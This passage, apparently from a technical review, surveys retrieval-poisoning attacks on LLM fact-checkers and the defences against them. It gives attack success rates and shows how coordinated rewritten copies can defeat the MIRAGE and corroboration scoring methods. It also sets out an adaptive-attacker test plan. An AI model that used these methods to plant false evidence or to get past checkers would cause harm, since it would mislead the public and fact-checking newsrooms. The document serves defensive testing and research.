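Research on this began with short claims and older models. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), Du, Bosselut and Manning added fabricated documents to a checker's evidence or altered existing ones, which significantly lowered its performance on three benchmarks. In *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), Abdelnabi and Fritz classified ways to manipulate the evidence used by checkers that rely on Wikipedia, and varied how much the attacker knew about the system.

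The newer experiments below mostly use closed collections, which are fixed sets of stored passages. The researchers added the false material themselves, so their results don't show how hard it is to get a page indexed and ranked on the open web. The planted texts in the three attack studies were also single sentences or short passages, not full articles.

### Why published reasons help the attacker

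A checker that splits a claim into questions has some protection against planted evidence. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A checker that asks who first published the story can still find genuine evidence leading to a satirical website, because the false evidence about the letter doesn't answer that question.

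He and colleagues tested two checkers of this kind, DEFAME and InFact, and a simple one that searches with the claim itself. All three used GPT-4o-mini. Each claim came with its own closed collection of about 823 items from Google searches, to which the researchers added false snippets of up to 30 words. In the main tests, the number of added snippets ranged from 1% of the collection (about eight) to 8% (about 66). The table shows how often false evidence reversed a correct verdict, both when it addressed the claim as a whole and when it came from Fact2Fiction, which targets the separate questions.

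| Checker | Whole claim, 1% | Separate questions, 1% | Whole claim, 8% | Separate questions, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim helped against the first kind of evidence but lost most of that advantage against the second. The share of false material in the collection is also a poor measure of its influence. When Fact2Fiction's snippets made up 1% of the collection, they accounted for 65% of what DEFAME retrieved.

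The attacker first submits the claim and reads the checker's reasons to learn which fact the false evidence has to contradict and which questions mattered most to the verdict. Knowing which questions mattered most helped the attack more. When He and colleagues spread the 1% evenly over the questions instead of concentrating it on the important ones, the success rate against InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. When they instead ignored the reasons in writing the false answers, it fell only to 43.4%. With 8%, spreading the snippets evenly lowered the success rate by just three points, because there were enough snippets to cover every question.

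Hiding the reasons would therefore hinder an attacker who can plant only a little text. But the attack on the whole claim, which did not use them, still reversed about a third of DEFAME's and InFact's verdicts at 1%.

He and colleagues call current defences ineffective, which is a little harsh. Rewording the claim before the search helped only slightly, but a filter that groups the retrieved texts by embedding and discards the most tightly packed group cut the attack success rate from 42.4% to 26.0% for DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% for InFact. The filter could also discard accurate reports of the same event, since these can form a tight group too.

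### When credible evidence is also present

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, tested whether a few false passages can mislead a fact-checker when the search also finds good evidence. They used four closed collections covering general, scientific, climate and health claims, and added one to five short false passages per claim, a rate they put at 0.93 per million stored passages. The attack reversed 86% of verdicts on average, but that average includes tests in which the checker read only five passages and the attacker had planted up to five, so every passage it read could be false.

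The tests with ten retrieved passages are more informative, because at least half of the passages were genuine. These are the results with GPT-4o as the checker:

| Claims | Verdicts reversed, one false passage | Verdicts reversed, five false passages |
|---|---|---|
| General (FEVER) | 44% | 63% |
| Health (HealthVer) | 21% | 59% |
| Science (SciFact) | 48% | 82% |
| Climate (Climate-FEVER) | 40% | 67% |

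A single false passage among ten was often enough to mislead a model. Models designed to reason at length did no better overall than GPT-4o, although all the models tested are older than those of December 2026.

The checkers received only the text of each passage. One planted passage was written as a Reuters report that a film studio had digitally placed Leonardo DiCaprio's face on another actor. Comparing the named publisher with the web address would have given good reason to distrust it. Wu and colleagues did not test checks of the source, publisher and date, which they acknowledge real checkers also use.

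Judging the claim against each passage separately and counting the verdicts as votes often made things worse. This is probably because many genuine passages are on the right subject but don't settle the claim, so they add no useful vote, while every planted passage adds a vote for the wrong verdict. Grouping the passages and rating the model's confidence in each group worked better. Agents that searched several times were also vulnerable. Attacks on them succeeded 37% to 65% of the time at first, and 88% to 94% of the time as the researchers planted more passages.

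Sometimes the model gave the wrong verdict, but its explanation included doubts about the evidence. An interface that shows only the verdict would hide those doubts.

### Discarding the evidence that doesn't fit

Qazi and colleagues also studied contaminated evidence, but only in training. They added five false sentences for each training claim to two closed collections of web reports. The false sentences made up 3.1% of RAWFC, which has three possible verdicts, and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW, which has six. They then trained a small model to give verdicts using the contaminated evidence and tested it with clean evidence. The results therefore show how learning from false evidence affects a checker, not how often a planted page reverses a verdict.

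On LIAR-RAW, the average F1 score fell by about half, from 0.27 to 0.14 or 0.13 depending on the embedding model. On RAWFC it fell by only about 0.04.

Their defence, GLAD, filters the search results before the verdict model reads them:

1. The system retrieves 20 sentences.
2. It gives each sentence a higher suspicion score if its embedding is far from those of the other 19.
3. It groups the sentences by the words they use, and raises the score of those that are far from the largest group or belong to a small one.
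4. It gives the two scores equal weight and keeps the ten least suspicious sentences.

The GLAD filter removed 70% to 86% of the false sentences. It discards half of the evidence, so choosing at random would have removed about 50% of them. An older defence, RAGDefender, removed 27% to 38%, which is worse than chance. GLAD restored 73% to 80% of the lost F1 on LIAR-RAW and made no clear difference when the evidence was clean. Qazi and colleagues did not test GLAD against an attacker who knew about it.

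GLAD discards texts that differ from the rest, while the filter that He and colleagues tested discards texts that are too alike. If most of the 20 results were rewrites of one falsehood, GLAD would probably keep them and discard the council notice. The other filter would be more likely to remove the rewrites, but it could also remove several honest reports that happen to agree.

### MIRAGE: a graph of claims that agree or conflict

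Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe a defence for systems that write long answers to questions. It compares individual sentences across sources:

1. The system retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It pairs sentences from different passages that share enough words, and a small model decides whether each pair agrees or conflicts. The sentences and these links form a graph.
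3. It searches for evidence against up to eight of the claims, using added words such as "myth" and "correction".
4. It scores each claim and removes claims when doing so leaves a better-supported, more consistent set.
5. If too many conflicts remain, or the remaining claims come from fewer than two websites, the system ignores the evidence and the model answers from memory. Otherwise, the model receives only the remaining claims.

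The tests used closed collections of web search results, in which the researchers replaced half or all of the retrieved passages with false versions. With half replaced, GPT-5-mini's factuality score was 54.4% without the defence and 80.5% with it. With all replaced, the scores were 37.7% and 73.7%, and the improvement came from the model answering from memory, because the defence rejected the evidence every time. A model's memory is little help with a recent local claim, so a fact-checker could respond with Not Enough Info instead.

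Eletter and colleagues assume that true claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. Their test suits that assumption, because a model altered each passage separately. Coordinated copies are a harder case, and the scoring formula shows why:

$$s = \ln(1 + n) + 0.5\,t + 0.3\,r$$

Here *n* is the number of other claims that agree, *t* is a trust rating for the website, and *r* is how well the passage matches the query, relative to the best match. Official sites have a trust rating of 0.8 and ordinary commercial ones 0.5. Suppose the false pages about green paint are on commercial sites with *r* = 1, and the notice is on an official site with *r* = 0.8.

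| Source | Others that agree | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Council notice, alone | 0 | 0.64 |
| False page, alone | 0 | 0.55 |
| Each of two false copies | 1 | 1.24 |
| Each of ten false copies | 9 | 2.85 |

The notice scores higher than a single false page, but two copies of that page would each score higher than the notice. Even on the least trusted kind of site, two copies would each score at least 0.79, while a lone claim on the most trusted kind can score at most 0.75.

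With ten copies, the notice also conflicts with all ten. If each conflict subtracts 0.9 points, keeping the notice lowers the total by more than eight points, so the system removes it. The ten copies then pass the final test because they agree perfectly and come from ten websites. The search for counter-evidence might find the notice again, but this would take at most about one point off each copy. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation repeated across sources may appear trustworthy.

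### Summaries that reward corroboration

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* proposes scoring whole sources by how informatively they agree with one another:

1. The system splits the sources into two random groups, summarises each group and breaks the summaries into claims.
2. It judges the sources in each group on the claims from the other group, so no source can influence the claims used to judge it.
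3. A model decides whether each source supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no position.
4. For each pair of sources, the system measures how often they agree about the same claim, then subtracts how often they would match on two different claims.
5. It drops sources with low average scores and writes a new summary from the rest.

The subtraction in the fourth step stops sources from earning credit for indiscriminate agreement. Two sources that contradict everything agree 100% of the time on the same claim and 100% of the time on different claims, so subtracting one from the other gives them a score of zero. In one test, four such sources outnumbered the truthful ones. Scoring by simple majority favoured the four, and 9.5% of the final answers were correct. The new method raised this to 74.2%.

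Copies of a specific falsehood are different, because they support some claims and reject others. Suppose five rewrites of the green-paint story support 80% of a large set of claims and contradict the other 20%, while one truthful source disagrees with them on every claim. Two rewrites always agree on the same claim and match on different claims 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so the pair scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The truthful source never agrees with a rewrite on the same claim but matches it on different claims 32% of the time, so that pair scores 0 − 0.32 = −0.32. Averaged over all its peers, each rewrite scores about 0.19 and the truthful source scores −0.32. With the cut-off of 0.06 used in the main experiments, the system would keep all five rewrites and drop the only accurate source.

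The main experiments did not test this. Each closed set of sources had more truthful ones than deceptive ones, and four of the truthful ones were paraphrases of the same reference text. The method therefore rewarded rewrites of one text, which happened to be true. Answer accuracy rose from 25.1% to 72.3% on one set of questions and from 15.6% to 77.1% on another.

A test on 43 questions with real web pages was less decisive. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%, but the deceptive sources' average score was 0.047, barely below the 0.049 of the lowest-scoring truthful group. The paper also acknowledges that if ten sources assert one thing and one asserts the opposite, agreement alone gives no reason to favour the single source.

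The screening method cost about seven cents per query. Wu and colleagues spent just over one cent on each successful false passage, so planting false evidence can be cheaper than screening for it.

### Counting origins instead of pages

Both defences need to recognise that ten pages may amount to one source. If MIRAGE merged the ten copies before scoring, their score would fall from 2.85 to 0.55, just below the council notice's score. The corroboration paper also suggests removing near-duplicates first, and it suggests giving more weight to sources with a good record so that one reliable source can outweigh many poor ones.

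Copies are hard to recognise because a language model can change nearly all the wording of an article, so a search for shared phrases would miss many rewrites. Comparing meanings would catch more, but would also treat honest reports by different witnesses to the same event as copies. A checker could instead look at where each page got its information. Ten articles that cite no document or named witness would then count as one unsupported assertion, while the council notice would count as a record from the body that ordered the paint. Two newspapers that both relied on the notice would not count as further evidence.

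The checker can also remove near-copies of the submitted text from its search results, which addresses the simplest case of a text supporting itself. A page published after the claim that cites nothing earlier is weak support, but the checker can't ignore all later pages, because corrections usually appear later. It also shouldn't treat its own stored summaries as new sources, since false claims can persist in reused text.

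If only the copies remain and none has a traceable origin, Not Enough Info is a better verdict than Supported. If a single primary source contradicts them, the checker should show that source to the user even when its scoring method favours the majority.

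## Testing a fact-checker against long generated text

None of the experiments described so far tracks a single false claim through every step of a checker that reads long articles. Aldahoul and Zaki came closest, but they tested only one length, kept every false headline in the store and included no debunkings. Anyone who builds or buys a checker would therefore need to run this test themselves.

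### Building the test texts

A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect claims with known verdicts, and pair each false claim with a true one that differs in a single detail. The twin of the green-paint claim says that Tarnwick council painted its lighthouse red and white in 2019.
2. Write a short version and several long versions of each claim, with the same padding for both members of a pair.
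3. Vary the length, the drift in subject and the position of the claim separately.
4. Add a debunking for each pair, which quotes the false claim and rejects it.
5. Have people confirm that each text still makes the claim it is supposed to make.
6. Run the checker and save the output of every step.
7. Let an attacker revise the texts that the checker caught, using a fixed number of queries.

The test needs a true version of each false text, because otherwise a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The text added to make each version longer has to be true as well. Models often invent details when they expand a text, and a checker that rejected a text because of an invented opening date would be wrongly credited with finding the false claim about green paint.

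The tester can change only the length by adding material about the lighthouse. To change only the drift, the tester keeps the article at 500 words and replaces sentences about the lighthouse with ones about bins or school budgets. To change only the position, the tester moves the sentence with the claim. Length and position also need testing together, because an embedding model that cuts off its input after about 380 words will miss the end of a 500-word article but not the end of a 150-word one.

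Three lengths and three positions make nine combinations. Two more degrees of drift at 500 words bring the total to 11 long versions, and the short version makes 12. Each pair needs 24 texts plus a debunking, so 200 pairs make 5,000 texts.

At least two readers who don't know what the checker decided should judge whether each version still makes the same claim, because automatic tests of meaning miss some changes. The versions share most of their padding, so the readers can concentrate on the sentence with the claim and whether it still makes sense in each position.

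### Letting an attacker adapt

The attacker, usually another language model, revises the text in response to the checker's verdict. Testers should also tell it which defences the checker uses. Bethany and colleagues' simplification step, for example, has been tested only against attacks written before they added it.

Aldahoul and Zaki point out that many published attacks ignore query limits and the cost of each query. A tester should set a limit, such as the ten tries that Bethany and colleagues allowed, and report the success rate after each try. People should also reread the successful rewrites, so that one that changed the claim doesn't count as a miss by the fact-checker.

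Some attempts to mislead a fact-checker will succeed by luck. Pavlíček and colleagues found that the same request can get a different verdict when repeated. If a checker randomly misses a text 1.5% of the time, submitting it ten times gives about a 14% chance of at least one miss. Submitting each text ten times unchanged shows how much of the attacker's success comes from repetition alone.

### Scoring each step

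According to *SoK*, automated systems leave out some of the steps that make fact-checking trustworthy, or include them without stating what counts as doing them correctly. A test needs a pass mark for each step:

| Step | Passes if | Tarnwick example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | One extracted statement contains the whole claim | It names the council, the lighthouse, the colour and the year |
| Search | The pages passed on include enough evidence to settle the claim | The council notice is among them |
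| Summary | The deciding detail is still there | It says "red and white" |
| Verdict | The label for this claim is right | Refuted |

One case from Pavlíček and colleagues shows why the saved outputs matter. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours them, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule then changed the verdict to Not Enough Info because no supporting passage backed it, so someone who saw only the final answer might have blamed the search.

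The system labelled 33 claims Not Enough Info despite having complete evidence. The model itself reached no verdict on 15 of them, and validation rules overrode its verdict on the other 18.

Pavlíček and colleagues also compared small stores of relevant evidence with full collections. With the small stores, a single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate searches used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Running both versions helps a builder tell whether a checker has trouble finding evidence or using it. A test that uses articles also has to cover extraction.

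The tester should also give each step a correct input prepared by hand. If the verdict step is right for 95% of the sound summaries it receives in a normal run, but for only 85% of hand-written summaries covering every claim, the harder claims were probably failing at earlier steps, which made the verdict step look more accurate than it is.

### Which repair gains most

Suppose the checker extracts the claim in 90% of cases. When it does, it finds the right evidence 80% of the time. Given the right evidence, it writes a sound summary 90% of the time, and given a sound summary, it reaches the right verdict 95% of the time. The chance that all four steps succeed is

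$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.62$$

| Step | Success rate | Texts still on track, of 1,000 | All four succeed, if this step's errors are halved | All four succeed, if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 90% | 900 | 65% | 68% |
| Search | 80% | 720 | 69% | 77% |
| Summary | 90% | 648 | 65% | 68% |
| Verdict | 95% | 616 | 63% | 65% |

Perfectly repairing the search step would gain about 15 points, more than repairing any other step. A better model for the verdict step could add only three points. Extraction loses 100 texts and the summary step loses 72, but perfectly repairing either would gain the same amount, because some of the texts rescued at extraction would fail at a later step.

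The checker's accuracy can be higher than 62%, because a failed chain can still end in the right verdict. For example, the search may miss the council notice, and the model may still guess correctly that the claim is false. If a quarter of the 384 failed chains end in the right verdict, the checker's measured accuracy will be 71%. The models in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* sometimes gave a definite verdict even when they received only evidence written for other claims. A tester should therefore report both the share of right verdicts and the share for which every step also passed.

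### Taking the evidence away

Removing the evidence is a direct way to test whether a verdict depends on it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this for four rounds. The full evidence supported or refuted every claim, so a model that relied on the evidence should have switched to Not Enough Info once it was gone.

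The table shows the results on FEVER. The last two columns give the share of the initial accuracy that remained, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share left after one removal | Share left after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
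| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fact-checking training | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The most accurate model depended least on its evidence. Its training had included no cases where Not Enough Info was the right answer, so it may have learned to always label a claim as supported or refuted. That alone wouldn't explain why its answers stayed right so often. It may also have memorized facts or learned patterns in how FEVER claims are worded.

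An unchanged verdict after the first removal isn't always a fault, because another sentence may also settle the claim. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't guarantee they had removed all such sentences. The models are also older and mostly smaller than those in use in December 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current checkers.

Deng and colleagues' proposed remedy, REAL, trains a model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it. Without the evidence, the correct answer is Not Enough Info. Compared with standard training, REAL changed accuracy by about a percentage point or less on three of the four datasets, but lowered it from 84.5% to 74.9% on climate claims.

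For this check, the tester can rerun the verdict step twice on every claim that the checker judged correctly. The first rerun leaves out the council notice and any other passage that settles the claim, and the answer should become Not Enough Info. The second changes the notice to say that the council painted the lighthouse green, and the answer should become Supported. This takes two more verdict calls per claim but no new searches. Some of the claims should concern invented places like Tarnwick, with evidence in a closed collection, so that the model can't answer from memory.

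In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) made similar changes to the evidence for 190 claims in each of four languages. In English, Llama 3.1 8B was right 80% of the time with the original evidence. Its accuracy fell to 56% after the milder of two rounds of deletions, which targeted the sentences most similar to the claim, and to 17% after the more severe of two rounds of misleading edits.

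These drops are weaknesses, as Shah says, in a checker that faces doctored evidence. But Shah counted only Refuted as correct, even when the evidence no longer refuted the claim, so a model that faithfully followed the altered evidence would also have scored badly. A tester should therefore score the removal check separately from a test of planted evidence. Shah's results also differed greatly by language. With the original evidence, the same model scored only 18% in Romanian, so a tester should cover every language the checker will handle.

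### How many texts are enough

Suppose the checker catches the false claim in all 200 texts of one version. If its true failure rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

$$(1 - 0.015)^{200} \approx 0.05$$

The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence. A platform that received 100,000 such articles could still miss about 1,500 of them. When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

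The 11 long versions of a claim don't count as 11 independent trials, because a claim that is hard to find in one version is probably hard to find in the others. Spreading 200 different claims over the 11 versions would solve that problem but leave only about 18 claims per version. Even with no failures in 18 trials, the failure rate could be as high as 15%.

Comparisons need large samples too. A success rate of 62% measured on 200 claims is uncertain by about seven points either way, which is almost as much as the checker would gain by halving its search errors. With 1,000 claims, the uncertainty falls to about three points. Testing the old and new checkers on the same claims also helps, because the tester can count how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong.

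These calculations apply to texts like those in the test. An attacker will look for a kind of text that the tester left out.

### What checking costs

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, compared the cost of generating false or misleading articles with the cost of checking them. They tested seven models with seven generation methods on 60 topics. For each combination, the model had to invent one article and rewrite a real one misleadingly, which made 5,880 attempts in total. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the articles using web search.

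| Model that wrote the article | Generating, in US cents | Checking, in US cents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| Average of all seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio varies so much mainly because the price of generation differs between models. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article. The generation figures leave out failed attempts and refusals, so they understate what an attacker would pay. When the researchers simply asked for an invented article, the models refused about two thirds of the time.

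Searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. Huang and colleagues assumed a price of 2.5 cents per search, which implies that the agent ran fewer than five searches per article on average. A checker that searched once for each of 12 statements would spend 30 cents on searches alone. At the average cost in the table, checking the 5,000 test texts would cost about $890, which most organisations could afford. Paying people to confirm the claims would probably cost more.

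Huang and colleagues also had a language model score each article on five scales: how many checkable claims it contains, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources look, how well it imitates journalism, and how much effort it would take to check. The first four concern whether someone screening articles would choose to check it. No method of generation scored highest on all five.

### Limits on length

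A cap on length makes the checker's workload predictable, but writers can exploit it. If the checker reads only the first 500 words, a writer can put the claim about the green paint at word 600. If it rejects longer texts, the writer can publish two short ones, with the council and the date in the first and the colour in the second.

A cap on the number of statements checked has the same weakness. Suppose an article contains 40 statements and the cap is 12. If the checker always takes the first 12, a writer can avoid detection by putting a false statement after them. Choosing 12 at random gives only a 30% chance of checking the false statement, but the writer can't predict which statements will be checked. Either way, the checker should report that it examined 12 of 40 statements, and it should never label the whole article Supported. The test set should include articles just below and just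 above the cap.

### Triage

Triage uses a quick first check to decide which texts get a full check. Matching texts against known falsehoods is a sensible start because it needs no web search. The system can then rank the remaining texts by possible harm, how many people have seen them, and whether they contain checkable claims.

An attacker can exploit the ranking by putting a false aside in an article that looks harmless, such as one about a harbour walk, which may never get a full check. The attacker can also produce many alarming articles that use up the budget while something else gets through. The invented articles in *VEX-Bench* often named real institutions alongside people who don't exist, which could make them look both credible and important. Huang and colleagues warn that such articles would attract scarce checking resources, but they scored the articles' appearance and did not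 observe a newsroom choosing between them.

The system should also fully check a random sample of the texts it ranked low, to estimate how many falsehoods the ranking misses. Checking 5% of 10,000 such texts would cost about $90 at the average price in *VEX-Bench*.

### Referral to people

A checker can refer a text to human reviewers when the evidence is missing or contradictory, so an attacker could try to use up the reviewers' time. At the average price in *VEX-Bench*, 1,000 articles cost $14.50 to generate. If all of them reached a team that can review 50 a day, the team would need 20 days to review them.

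People have already tried to overload human fact-checkers. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) describes a pro-Russian campaign that sent emails and social media mentions to more than 800 organisations, urging them to verify fabricated material. It aimed to divert journalists' resources, and perhaps to spread the stories through published debunkings. The campaign was still active in 2026. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) reports 141 different videos about elections in Germany between 30 June and 28 August. Most of this material is short videos and images, so it shows that some people want to overload fact-checkers, but not how well long articles would do it.

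SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that fact-checking newsrooms in Southeast Europe at first took some of the emails for genuine enquiries. After they warned each other and learned to recognise the messages, the campaign lost much of its effect on them. Repetition also made the campaign easier to recognise. ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) found 269 posts in 21 days that reused the same stories and formats in predictable ways.

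A thousand generated articles that repeat the same ten false claims require only ten decisions, even if their wording varies widely. The checker should group articles by the claims extracted from them, not by the overall similarity of their text. Otherwise, an attacker could add a new falsehood to a copy of a familiar article, and the system would group it with the others. People also work faster if they see the disputed claim and the evidence for and against it, with the full article available if they need it.

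A tester can send 1,000 generated articles through the system along with 50 genuine requests and record how long the genuine requests wait.
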